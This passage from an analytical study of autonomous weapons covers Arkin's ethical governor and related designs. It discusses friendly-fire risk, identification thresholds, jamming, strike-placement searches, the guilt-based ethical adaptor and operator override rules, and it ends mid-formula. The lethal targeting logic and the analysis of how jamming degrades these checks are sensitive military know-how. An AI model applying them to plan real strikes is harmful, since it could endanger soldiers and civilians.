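If smoke hides the target, the software's certainty should fall below the threshold, and the robot holds its fire. A missing image is therefore safer than a missing IFF reply, as long as the governor requires positive evidence that the target is an enemy. An outdated identification is more dangerous than a missing image, because a drone may identify an enemy truck, lose it behind trees, then pick up a friendly truck on the other side and still label it an enemy. To prevent this, the governor would have to make the robot identify the target again whenever it lost track of it.

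The worst case is a confident mistake, and research with people suggests when to expect one. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which the features that separated friends from enemies became unreliable. People shot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. When the uncertainty concerned the enemy's features, people missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. Image software may well behave similarly. If its training pictures show friendly soldiers only in standard uniform with standard rifles, it will probably do worst with friends carrying captured weapons.

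### Planned boundaries

Planners can load boundaries into the robot before launch, and the enemy cannot jam a file that is already on board. But a boundary shows only where friendly forces are supposed to be. If planners leave a friendly outpost off the map, the governor will treat it as ground where the robot may attack. If the front line moves after launch, the robot will still apply the old boundary. Two swapped digits in a coordinate can also put a kill zone over a friendly position.

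The robot must also know its own location and the target's. If jamming has thrown its navigation off by 500 metres, it may attack on the wrong side of the boundary even though it is following the boundary exactly as stored.

Boundaries also affect how much weight the other evidence deserves, because they change the mix of people a robot will meet. Trsek recommends autonomous weapons for air-to-air combat and strikes on pre-planned targets, but accepts that close air support, where friends and enemies are near each other, may be too difficult. This recommendation is partly a claim about how well sensors work, but it also sensibly selects missions where very few of the contacts are friends, which greatly affects how many friends the robot hits.

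### What an identification threshold achieves

Even if a robot's identification system is equally accurate everywhere, a larger share of its attacks will hit friends when more of its contacts are friends. Suppose the system mistakes 2 percent of friends for enemies and recognises 90 percent of enemies, and the robot attacks every contact identified as an enemy. If it meets 5 friends and 95 enemies, it attacks on average 0.1 friends and 85.5 enemies, so about 0.12 percent of its attacks hit friends. With 50 friends and 50 enemies, it attacks one friend and 45 enemies, and the share rises to about 2.2 percent. With 90 friends and 10 enemies, it attacks 1.8 friends and 9 enemies, so one attack in six hits a friend.

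In general, if f is the proportion of contacts who are friends, m the proportion of friends the system mistakes for enemies, and h the proportion of enemies it recognises, then

share of attacks that hit friends = fm / (fm + (1 − f)h).

A manufacturer can measure m and h on a test range, but smoke, unfamiliar uniforms and enemy deception will change both in combat. The proportion f depends on where the robot is deployed, not on the robot itself. A robot with an excellent record deep in enemy territory could have a much worse one when a commander moves it to defend a crowded friendly base, even with the same software.

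This creates a problem for Arkin's governor, which compares a certainty, λ, with a minimum, τ. The same λ can correspond to different probabilities that the target is an enemy. In the example, the system labels 90 percent of enemies and 2 percent of friends as enemies, so the label is 45 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If half the contacts are friends, a target labeled an enemy is about 98 percent likely to be one. If 90 percent are friends, it is only 83 percent likely. Software tuned on equal numbers of friends and enemies might report 98 percent in both situations, so an attack would pass a 95 percent threshold even where one target in six was a friend. The governor needs to adjust λ for the local mix of friends and enemies, which it could estimate from blue force tracking and the planned boundaries.

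The choice of τ also implies a judgement about costs. If λ is accurate, firing is better than holding fire when the expected harm from hitting a friend is smaller than the expected harm from sparing an enemy. That gives

τ = C / (C + 1),

where C is how many times worse it is to hit a friend than to spare an enemy. A threshold of 95 percent means that C is 19, and 99 percent means that it is 99. A commander who would not know how to choose between 95 and 99 percent might have a better idea of how many escaped enemies are as bad as one dead friend.

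If an image falls short of the threshold, the robot can take another, but the governor has to combine the results properly. If it approves the attack as soon as any single image passes, each new image adds another chance of mistaking a friend for an enemy. With a 2 percent chance of a mistake per image, and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one in ten images is 18 percent. Real mistakes tend to repeat from one image to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 2 percent.

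### The cost of wrongly holding fire

Commanders can require the robot to be more confident before it fires, but it will then attack fewer enemies. Trsek acknowledges that a weapon that cannot reach the required confidence doesn't fire, and the mission may fail. Dean and Handley's *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (2006) lists unnecessary risk to one's own forces and missed opportunities among the consequences of bad identification.

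With a stricter threshold for classifying someone as an enemy, the robot mistakes fewer friends for enemies but also recognises fewer enemies. In a hypothetical case, a stricter threshold might cut the proportion of friends mistaken for enemies from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, while cutting the proportion of enemies recognised from 90 percent to 60 percent.

| Friends among 100 contacts | Threshold | Friends attacked | Enemies attacked | Enemies not attacked | Share of attacks that hit friends |
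|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Looser | 0.1 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 0.12% |
| 5 | Stricter | 0.025 | 57 | 38 | 0.04% |
| 50 | Looser | 1 | 45 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 50 | Stricter | 0.25 | 30 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 90 | Looser | 1.8 | 9 | 1 | 17% |
| 90 | Stricter | 0.45 | 6 | 4 | 7% |

With 5 friends, the stricter threshold spares an average of 0.075 friends and leaves 28.5 more enemies unharmed. If every attack kills one person and only friendly lives count, the stricter threshold does more harm than good when each of those enemies has more than about a 1 in 380 chance of later killing a friend. That break-even chance rises to 1 in 20 with 50 friends and 45 percent with 90, so with 90 friends the stricter threshold is very likely worth it.

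A single confidence threshold for all missions therefore seems like a mistake. Trsek suggests that commanders could vary the threshold by type of target, and argues that machines would apply it more uniformly than people can. Judging by the calculation, commanders should vary it by place too. They should also consider what an enemy is likely to do if spared. A truck driving away from the front may kill nobody for a week, but a machine-gun crew firing at a friendly platoon may kill somebody in the next minute.

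The table overstates how many enemies a cautious robot spares, because it counts every enemy the robot doesn't attack immediately. Some of them will still be there when the robot looks again, or when a human operator has checked the picture. This second chance helps much more with a parked vehicle than with an ambush.

### What happens when people use these aids

Bryant and Smith tested IFF and tracking on 24 volunteers from their laboratory and local universities. Each volunteer guarded a checkpoint in a modified version of the video game Unreal Tournament 2004, while computer-controlled soldiers walked into view one at a time. The volunteers had to shoot only enemies, who differed from friends in their weapon, their uniform, their walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. People in pilot studies had been overly cautious for fear of shooting friends, so the researchers told the volunteers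 that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage.

Each volunteer did the task under three conditions: unaided, with an IFF device on the rifle, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots. Both devices significantly reduced the proportion of friends shot and increased the proportion of enemies shot, and the two devices did not differ significantly on either measure. The results are encouraging because they mean that better information can reduce both kinds of error, shooting friends and failing to shoot enemies, which changing the threshold cannot do.

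In a second experiment, again with 24 volunteers, the researchers tested the effect of a ten-second delay in the map. They discarded one person's data because that person performed poorly overall. Everyone did one round with a live map, one with an unannounced delay, one with a delay they had been told about, and a final round with a live map. The volunteers still shot more than 90 percent of enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends in both rounds with a delay. Telling them about the delay made no significant difference.

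The volunteers probably saw a figure where the map showed no blue dot and assumed it was an enemy. In the game, as on a real battlefield, a friend could walk away from his displayed position within the ten-second delay. The statistics fit this explanation, because the delay made people more likely to shoot in general but did not significantly change the experiment's overall measure of how well they told friends from enemies, which combines the two rates.

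The warning didn't help, which is a little surprising. Everyone did the unannounced round first, so some people may already have settled into a habit or noticed the delay themselves. The design can't separate these possibilities from a real inability to correct for old data.

A later Canadian study found much less harm from bad position data. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2019), 36 participants led a simulated infantry section to find and support another force in contact with the enemy, using a map with accurate tracking, inaccurate tracking or no tracking. Participants with tracking engaged the enemy faster, but other measures of performance did not differ significantly, and inaccurate tracking did not make performance worse. In a second experiment, on attacks in which an unexpected event could affect the decision to go ahead, tracking helped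 participants detect the event. Accurate tracking sped up some decisions and made participants more confident about where friendly forces were, but no better at locating them.

The two studies probably differ because their participants used the positions for different purposes. Somebody trying to reach a friendly unit can tolerate an icon that is 20 metres off, because the unit will come into sight before the error matters, but that error is too large for somebody deciding whether the man in the rifle sight is the man on the map. A governor also uses positions to decide whether a target is friendly, so Bryant and Smith's results are more relevant to it, even though their task was simpler and their sample smaller.

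### Trust in an unreliable aid

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied how far people rely on an IFF aid that sometimes fails to recognise friends. Earlier studies of automation had often only counted how frequently people followed an aid's advice. In the work Bryant summarises, the three researchers instead calculated how ready participants should be to shoot, given the proportion of enemies, the aid's reliability and the experiment's rewards and penalties, and compared this with what participants did. Participants who shot too readily when there was no friendly reply were relying on the aid too much.

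Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. They relied more on the aid when they trusted it more, but their trust did not closely match its true accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a follow-up experiment, participants distinguished targets better when a graphic on the display faded as reliability fell.

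This result seems hard to reconcile with the ten-second-delay experiment, in which the warning didn't help. One possible reason is that the information about reliability was easier to use. A person who knows that a third of the silent contacts are friends should shoot less when there is no reply, but a person who knows that the map is ten seconds old has to work out where each dot has moved since, while watching a man with a rifle.

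*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes an infantry experiment that varied the reliability of an identification aid for the M16 rifle and how much participants could see. Both factors significantly affected the number of friends shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected the number of enemies missed. In this experiment, using the aid did not slow participants down by any practical amount.

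Expectations also affect identification. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after a briefing about a general threat. The briefing made them more likely to report hostile contacts and marginally increased the number of friends and neutrals they mistook for enemies, but it did not significantly improve their ability to spot real enemies. A designer who sets a governor to expect mostly enemies could produce a similar effect.

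### A governor without eyes

In all these experiments, the aid supplemented what people could see for themselves. A volunteer whose map showed no blue dot could still look at the soldier's uniform. A governor cannot make a separate observation, so if the network omits a friendly soldier whom the camera software has labelled as an enemy, the governor has no other information with which to correct the error.

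For this reason, the experiments probably understate how much bad data would harm a governor. Participants could look for themselves and had been warned, but they still shot more friendly forces when the map was ten seconds old. A program that assumed no friendly forces were present where the map showed none would make the same mistake every time the map omitted them.

But autonomous weapons needn't repeat some of the human failures. A program can timestamp every position report and use the formula above to enlarge the circle as the report ages, whereas a distracted person may forget the delay. The program can also send an IFF query before every shot, no matter how many came before. Engineers can set how much weight it gives a missing reply, based on the equipment's measured reliability.

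The engineer may then trust the transponders too much and set that weight too high. Suppose tests show that 95 percent of friendly transponders reply, and the engineer builds this number into the governor. In battle, damage, dust and flat batteries reduce it to 70 percent, so six times as many friendly units fail to reply as the engineer allowed for. The human experiments suggest keeping the estimate of reliability up to date. The robot could regularly query friendly units whose positions it already has from the tracking network and count how many answer. If the proportion drops, the governor should give less weight to silence, just as people did when they were told how reliable the aid was.

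Combining sources helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If the camera software mistakes 2 percent of friends for enemies and 5 percent of friends fail to reply to the IFF signal, the chance of both is 0.1 percent when the two failures are unrelated. But they often have a common cause. Dust can hide a vehicle's markings and disrupt the IFF signal, and a shell that damages a vehicle can change its appearance and cut the power to its transponder. If half of the friends the camera misidentifies also have no working transponder, the combined chance is 1 percent, ten times higher. Testing each sensor separately on a range would not reveal this overlap.

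### Jamming and false signals

An enemy has good reason to attack all of these signals. Jamming the IFF frequency stops the weapon from receiving replies from friendly units. Jamming the tracking network leaves the weapon with each unit's last reported position while the unit moves away from it, and jamming GPS stops the trackers from working out new positions. False GPS signals are worse, because a tracker may then report recent and precise but wrong positions, which a check on the data's age would not catch. The governor could compare each report with the unit's previous position and plausible speed, but an enemy who shifted the position gradually might get past that check.

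An enemy who knows how the governor handles missing data can exploit it by jamming. If the governor allows attacks when data are missing, jamming may lead the robot to kill its own side. If it blocks them, the enemy can use jamming to prevent the robot from attacking.

The growing circle is a compromise between the two defaults. Suppose a friendly patrol on foot was two kilometres from the target when its last report arrived, and the weapon is dangerous within 200 metres. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the patrol would need 20 minutes to walk into danger, so the governor can keep permitting attacks there for 20 minutes after the jamming begins. If the patrol is in vehicles that could cover 10 metres a second, the governor has to stop permitting them after three minutes. The area where the robot may attack shrinks gradually, starting with the places nearest to friendly units. This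 works only for friendly forces that were already on the network.

Jamming is also one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons, because a drone that needs no operator can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link. The same jamming can block reports of where friendly forces are. The drones in the Chasiv Yar test had no link to their operators, so the operators could not have warned them about a patrol that entered the area after launch. A designer could add a separate receiver for position reports, but the enemy could jam that too.

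IFF suits such a drone better because it needs only a signal between the drone and the target, not a network. A short exchange in a narrow beam at close range is harder to jam than a long-distance link. But the drone would have to carry an interrogator, and friendly soldiers on the ground would have to carry transponders. Bryant and Smith list cost, size and weight among the reasons armies have struggled to field IFF on the ground, and all three matter more for a cheap quadcopter that flies once than for a tank. An army could buy interrogators for its drones and still leave most of its infantry without transponders. Most friendly soldiers would then send no reply, so a missing reply would be almost no evidence that a soldier is an enemy.

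## How the proportionality calculation counts friendly casualties

When the identification threshold, the prohibitions and the obligations all allow an attack, the governor uses the proportionality calculation to choose a weapon and decide where it should land. This calculation is the only part of Arkin's prototype that counts friendly casualties before a strike. Unless someone has written a prohibition covering the squad behind the barn, it determines whether the drone drops a bomb, uses a smaller weapon or leaves the mortar crew alone.

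### The search for a weapon

The calculation starts from the target, its surroundings and its military necessity level, a score from 1 to 5 for the target's importance. It then works through the drone's weapons:

1. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would do so. A release position is the point where the drone lets the weapon go, and it determines where the weapon lands.
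3. It discards every position that would break a prohibition.
4. It estimates the harm from each remaining position, which the designers call "carnage", and keeps the position with the lowest figure.
5. If the target's necessity level permits that much harm, the governor allows the attack from that position. If not, the search starts again with a less effective weapon. When no weapons are left, the governor blocks the attack.

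The designers made up the weapon figures for their demonstration. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Combatant radius | Noncombatant radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 (500-pound guided bomb) | 90% | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

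A real 500-pound bomb does not reliably destroy vehicles 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away, so these numbers are useful for following the logic but not for judging real strikes.

The designers also made up the table that decides how much harm is acceptable:

| Military necessity level | Most collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

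"Carnage" includes structural damage and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. The designers describe the method as utilitarian, meaning that it compares outcomes by their total harm. They did not publish the numbers that separate low from medium or medium from high, or specify how the program adds building damage and deaths together.

Including combatants in that total is odd. If dead enemy soldiers counted towards the limit, the governor would be more likely to block an attack on thirty soldiers than on three, even with nobody else nearby. The designers probably didn't intend this. In their demonstration they compared release positions by civilian casualties, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later defined collateral damage in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian property. That definition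 counts friendly casualties but not enemy ones, as a rule against friendly fire needs to.

### The hospital, the apartment building and the taxi

The designers demonstrated the search with an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy has a necessity level of 2, so the governor may accept only low collateral damage. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys applies, so the search begins with the bomb.

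The bomb is effective against vehicles within 1,000 feet, so the search can move the impact point several hundred feet from the convoy and still count the convoy as destroyed. It discards release positions that would put the hospital inside the structural damage radius, because the laws of war prohibit attacks on hospitals. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building. No prohibition covers that building, but the harm would be too high for a level 2 target. The search then finds a position that damages neither building, although the blast might kill the people in the taxi. The governor accepts this as low collateral damage and lets the drone attack.

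The apartment building therefore has weaker protection than the hospital. If the convoy had been a level 5 target, the table would have permitted the bomb to hit the building, although the search would still have selected a less harmful position if it found one. The designers could have given a friendly squad either kind of protection. By including friendly casualties in the estimate, they treated friendly troops more like the people in the apartment building.

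Neither of the governor's two published demonstration scenarios has friendly troops near a target. The program may well handle such troops correctly, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that it does.

The scenario suggests how to write a prohibition without a fixed distance. The hospital's closeness to the convoy does not block the attack outright, because the search applies the prohibition to the blast from each release position. In the same way, a ban on using a weapon when friendly troops are within its radius could rule out the bomb and still permit the chain gun.

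### Which radius applies to friendly troops

Suppose the target of a GBU-12 bomb is a convoy, eight friendly soldiers are 1,500 feet away from it, and no civilians are nearby. The soldiers are outside the bomb's combatant radius of 1,000 feet but inside its noncombatant radius of 2,000 feet. The designers did not specify which radius applies to friendly forces, so the estimate could be either zero or eight friendly casualties.

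Applying the combatant radius to friendly soldiers is defensible, because fragments affect soldiers on both sides in the same way, and a soldier with a helmet and body armour is harder to injure than a civilian.

In most attacks, though, a planner needs one radius within which the weapon will probably kill the enemy, and another beyond which it will almost never kill people the planner wants to spare. The second radius is always larger, for soldiers as well as civilians, so the noncombatant radius seems the better choice for friendly troops.

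Doubling the radius has a drawback because it quadruples the area in which the bomb would endanger friendly troops, from 0.3 to about 1.2 square kilometres. In a crowded battle, friendly soldiers may be somewhere in that area most of the time.

The radius also determines whether moving the impact point can help. An impact point that destroys the target and spares a friend exists only if

s > R_f − R_t,

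where s is the distance between the friend and the target, R_f is the radius that applies to friends and R_t is the radius that applies to the target. With the noncombatant radius for friends, s must be more than 1,000 feet for the bomb but only 10 feet for the Hellfire. The squad behind the barn is about 130 feet from the mortar crew. If the same radii applied to an attack on the crew, no impact point for the bomb would spare the squad, but a Hellfire could.

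If the program uses the combatant radius for friends, the two radii are equal, and almost any separation between the crew and the squad is enough to spare the squad in the calculation. The program's search could place the bomb 950 feet beyond the crew and 1,080 feet from the squad. The program would then count the whole crew as dead and the whole squad as unharmed, although a real bomb's effects don't stop abruptly at a fixed distance.

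### Three ways to count eight soldiers

A designer could add friendly casualties to the total, give them extra weight, or ban any release position that puts a friend inside the radius. To compare these rules, suppose that low collateral damage means up to 5 casualties, medium means 6 to 20 and high means more than 20. Suppose also that the weighted rule counts each friendly soldier as three people. For the bomb that lands on the convoy with eight soldiers 1,500 feet away, the results are:

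| Radius for friends | Rule | Estimate | Necessity levels that permit the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Any of the three | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| 2,000 feet | Friends added to the total | 8 (medium) | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2,000 feet | Friends counted three times | 24 (high) | 5 |
| 2,000 feet | Ban on friends inside the radius | Position discarded | None |

The radius can matter more than the rule. With the smaller radius, all three rules permit the attack even for the least important target.

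With the larger radius, the search would probably move the bomb. Moving the impact point slightly more than 500 feet directly away from the soldiers would put them outside the radius while keeping the convoy within range. All three rules would lead to a harmless position like this one, if the map allowed it. With the smaller radius, the search would not need to move the bomb, because its estimate would already be zero.

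The rules give different results when every position harms somebody. Suppose the only other usable position spares the soldiers but puts a bus with 12 civilians inside the radius. If the program adds friends to the total, it counts 8 casualties near the soldiers and 12 near the bus, so it drops the bomb near the soldiers. If it counts each soldier three times, the total near the soldiers rises to 24, so it drops the bomb near the bus. The ban also leaves only the position near the bus, and would do so even if one soldier were at risk instead of eight.

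Stricter protection for friendly troops can therefore shift harm onto civilians. If the program gives a friendly casualty three times the weight of a civilian one, it would allow two civilian casualties to avoid one friendly casualty. Whether any such weight is justified is a moral question. A designer who does not want to answer it could combine the ban with a rule against moving a strike towards civilians to protect soldiers. The governor would then have to use a smaller weapon or hold its fire.

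### Stopping at the first acceptable weapon

The search can miss a weapon that would do less harm, whichever rule the designer chooses, because it begins with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable position.

The bomb might have killed the taxi's occupants, for example, but the drone also carried four Hellfire missiles with a noncombatant radius of 20 feet. A Hellfire would very likely have spared the taxi and both buildings. The search never tested a Hellfire because a possible death in the taxi was already acceptable for a level 2 target.

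The prototype minimises harm among the positions for one weapon, but it does not check whether another weapon would be better. This fits badly with the principle that the designers wanted the calculation to follow. Arkin and colleagues took that principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that attackers must deliberately reduce harm to civilians as far as possible, not merely avoid intending it.

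The defence of the prototype is that a missile with a 20 percent chance of success is a poor substitute for a bomb with a 90 percent chance. An enemy who survives may go on to kill friendly troops. Suppose a hospital on the far side of the convoy prevents the governor from moving the bomb, so that the choice is between a bomb that harms eight friendly soldiers and missiles that harm none. If civilians are not at risk from either, the expected number of friendly casualties is

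H + (1 − p)k,

where H is the number the strike itself causes, p is the chance that it destroys the convoy, and k is the number the convoy would cause if it survived.

The expected casualties are 8 + 0.1k for the bomb and 0.8k for one missile, where k is the number of friendly casualties the convoy would cause if it survived. The bomb is therefore better only if k is at least 12. Firing all four missiles raises the chance of success to 59 percent, if each has an independent 20 percent chance, and the bomb is then better only if k is at least 26.

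A governor could make this comparison for every weapon before choosing one. The extra computation is trivial for so few weapons, but somebody would have to estimate k. Even a rough estimate seems better than the prototype's rule. If friendly casualties were simply added to the total, that rule would choose the bomb in this example for any target at level 3 or above.

### No limit at level 5

At necessity level 5, the table permits high collateral damage, and "high" has no upper limit. If friendly casualties are counted only as part of the total, the governor could approve a strike predicted to kill eight or even eighty friendly soldiers. It would search for a less harmful position, but if it found none, the table would not stop the attack.

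Giving friendly casualties extra weight would steer the search towards positions that spare friendly troops, but it wouldn't make the governor block an attack at level 5. Counting each soldier three times, or even a thousand times, only moves the total further into the "high" category, which level 5 permits. Blocking the attack would require a ban or a separate limit on friendly casualties.

Some commanders, like the officer in Vietnam who accepted casualties from his own artillery, would want a high limit in an emergency. But he made that judgement about a particular assault. A score of 5 means only that a target is important, so an enemy headquarters could score 5 even if it posed no immediate danger to the friendly soldiers beside it.

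The opposite problem occurs at the lower levels. In the demonstration, the designers assigned small groups of enemy units level 2 because the area contained no known high-priority targets. A machine-gun crew firing at a friendly platoon is also a small enemy group, and if it stayed at level 2, the governor might refuse a strike that would put one friendly soldier at risk but probably save ten.

A designer could fix this by raising the level of any target that is attacking friendly forces. The calculation would then weigh the friendly lives an attack could endanger against those it could save. The drone would need to identify who was firing at whom, which is harder than recognising a machine gun.

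### What happens after a friendly casualty

Arkin and colleagues describe a companion program, the ethical adaptor, that gives friendly casualties a much greater weight. After each strike, it uses the robot's sensors and reports from people on the ground to work out what the weapon hit, then adds to a numerical score called "guilt". As the score rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it switches off all of them until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides it.

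In the demonstration, the score added after a strike was

a(∞F + N + 50E + 25S).

F is the number of friendly casualties and N the number of noncombatant casualties. E reflects how far civilian casualties exceeded the level allowed for a target of that importance, and S reflects the same for structural damage. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

The simulated robot, a helicopter on a mission of medium importance, bombed an enemy unit and killed two noncombatants it had not expected to harm. It also badly damaged a building. The score was 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 out of a maximum of 100, enough to switch off the bombs. The robot then used its Hellfire missiles against another target and caused more civilian casualties, which raised the score to the maximum. Friendly ground forces reported some of the damage, but none of them were hurt.

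A single friendly casualty would have raised the score to the maximum, however important the mission and even if the governor had predicted the casualty and approved the strike. The two programs therefore conflict. At level 5, the governor could allow eight friendly casualties to save a platoon, and the adaptor would then disarm the robot while the platoon was still under attack. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily for the demonstration, so the conflict is probably an oversight. It shows why a designer should decide at the same time how friendly casualties count before a strike and after it. If the governor also gave them infinite weight, its search would never select a position with a friend inside the radius, which would amount to a ban.

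Unlike the proportionality calculation, the adaptor could help a little when the robot mistakes its target. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel also raises the guilt score, so someone who realised that the robot had attacked a friendly patrol could stop it before it attacked another, provided they had a working link to it. Just under half of the people Arkin surveyed thought a robot with guilt would be beneficial.

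### Danger close and collateral damage estimation

Armed forces already have procedures for firing near their own troops. In training, US soldiers keep to minimum safe distances. In combat, where holding fire can also get soldiers killed, commanders use risk estimate distances, the ranges at which a weapon has a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier.

According to SimCT's *Danger Close*, a page about fire-support simulation software, the person requesting artillery includes the words "danger close" in the call when friendly troops are within a set distance of the target. The phrase warns the people firing that an error could easily hit their own side, but it doesn't forbid the attack. For air strikes this close, US procedure requires the commander on the ground to accept the risk.

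These distances give a more realistic estimate than the prototype's circles. For eight soldiers, the expected number of casualties is 0.008 at the 0.1 percent distance and 0.8 at the 10 percent distance. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one casualty would be about 0.8 percent at the 0.1 percent distance and 57 percent at the 10 percent distance. The prototype can only count zero or eight casualties. A governor could instead add up each soldier's risk, after shortening the distances to allow for errors in the reported positions.

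The human figures are also limited because they are based on a soldier lying down in winter clothing and a helmet, who counts as a casualty only if he becomes unable to take part in an assault within five minutes. They therefore exclude wounded soldiers who can still fight for those five minutes, and they understate the danger to a soldier standing in a summer uniform. Risk also accumulates over repeated attacks. Ten attacks with a 0.1 percent risk each expose a soldier to a total risk of about 1 percent, which a governor that checks every attack separately would not account for.

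US forces use a different procedure for civilians, called collateral damage estimation. Planners estimate how a strike would affect civilians and civilian buildings near the target, and may change the weapon or the aim point to reduce the harm. Strikes with higher expected harm need approval from a more senior commander. The prototype's search resembles this procedure, but it adds friendly casualties to the same total. Human planners and commanders mostly treat the two risks separately, and different people often make the decisions about each.

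Separate limits for friendly and civilian casualties would suit a governor too. A designer could keep the necessity table for civilian harm and add a limit of 0.1 percent on the risk to any friendly soldier, which a ground commander could raise for a particular strike. Level 5 would then no longer permit unlimited friendly casualties, and the designer could set the limits without deciding how many civilians equal one soldier. That choice could still arise during the search, when moving a bomb away from soldiers brought it closer to civilians, so the designer would need a rule for those cases.

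The commander would also need a way to give permission. If the drone has no radio link, he would have to accept the higher risk to friendly soldiers before launch, for a defined area and a short period, and the soldiers might have moved by the time the drone arrived.

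## Other designs for restraining autonomous fire

Arkin's governor works just before a robot fires. Researchers have also designed checks that work earlier, while people are planning the mission, or later, when the weapon is in flight or has already hit something. A check before launch can use what planners know, while a check in flight can react to a squad that has just moved. In the published work on these designs, researchers did not test them on an armed robot in the field.

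| Design | Information it uses | What it does | When it acts | Friendly forces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility advisor | Operator's identity and training, the mission's rules | Makes named people accept the mission and each override | Before launch and at overrides | Not included | Partly built, one feasibility test |
| Command-set thresholds | Sensor data and confidence in the target's identity | Holds fire below the commander's figure | Just before firing | Could include positions | Proposal |
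| Minimally just weapon | What the weapon sees near the target | Aborts attacks on clearly protected people and places | Up to impact | Could include markings | Proposal |
| Ethical adaptor | Damage reports and criticism | Switches weapons off | After a strike | Counts casualties | Simulation |
| Codified-key protocol | Sensor data and reports from other robots | Starts or blocks attacks | Before and during an attack | Records friendly systems nearby | Proposal |
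| Formally verified agent | Possible plans and the rules each would break | Picks the least bad plan | Before acting | Not included | Proofs about unarmed examples |

### Accepting responsibility before launch

The responsibility advisor is a companion program to Arkin's governor. It addresses an objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that somebody must be responsible for a war crime, but that it would be unjust to blame the commanding officer for what a fully autonomous robot did. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reply in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that the problem can be solved if named people knowingly accept responsibility at every stage.

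The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks them. He chooses a mission from a list that his commander has approved. The program then shows him the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language and with related cases from the news, and he has to acknowledge each obligation. It also shows any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

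To test the program, an experimenter acted as a new user planning two missions. One was based on the cemetery incident, and the other on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew wounded an insurgent and was then told to kill him. The program displayed the relevant rules both times, but the test did not show whether a tired operator would read them or act differently afterwards. The team was running further experiments on whether the advice made people follow the rules more closely.

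The advisor shows the operator rules rather than a map, and it does not take friendly positions as input. It might still prevent some friendly fire by accident, because an operator who has to acknowledge "attack enemy infantry on the north road" may remember that a patrol is due back along that road. A designer could make this more reliable by adding a screen that lists every friendly unit expected in or near the kill zone, with its planned return time, and by having each unit's headquarters confirm the list.

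A check before launch seems like a cheap improvement. Failures of coordination were the largest category in the US Army's classification of direct-fire incidents, and the check could catch some of these without any sensors. It would also work for a drone that has no radio link in flight, but it would not help if a patrol got lost after the launch.

### Overriding the governor

The advisor also handles overrides. The robot has a permission-to-fire variable, which the governor normally controls and the operator can reverse:

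| Governor's decision | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Can fire |
| Fire | No override | Can fire |
| Fire | Override | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console. Allowing an attack that the governor has refused takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, who each send a coded message. The program first displays an explanation of every prohibition the attack would break, and the operator has to check them off individually. It then reports the override to higher authorities for review. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against such overrides, and suggest that designers might be wise to leave the option out so that the system can err only by not firing.

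The one-person stop is the most useful part of the design for preventing friendly fire, since people on the ground sometimes learn that a target is friendly before that information reaches any network. But it is dangerous if the table above is followed literally. Suppose the governor has approved an attack, and the operator hears that a friendly patrol is near the target and overrides the approval. A second later, the patrol's position report reaches the robot, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the second row of the table now applies, and the robot can fire.

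The designers describe different procedures for the two kinds of override, so they may have intended separate controls. A safer rule would be

may fire = (G or A) and not S,

where G is the governor's approval, A is a two-person authorisation and S is the operator's stop. The stop then works whatever the governor decides later.

The two-person procedure may be too slow for a squad that is being overrun and needs fire close to its own position, because two officers must first read explanations and exchange codes. The designers chose this procedure to make breaking the laws of war very difficult. But a ban on firing near friendly troops is a rule of engagement, and the commander whose soldiers are at risk may have good reason to lift it. A designer could still require two people to lift the hospital rule but let that commander lift the friendly-forces rule without a second person, using a code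 to stop an enemy from doing so on a captured radio. The code would show who gave permission, but it would not settle who is legally to blame if soldiers die.

### Thresholds as a command decision

In Arkin's governor, mission planners set the identification threshold. Trsek would instead have political leaders or senior commanders set it, deciding how much risk to accept on a mission. If they accepted a lower threshold to make sure the weapon was used, they would remain responsible for mistakes.

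Trsek defines the risk of a misidentification as

R = P × C,

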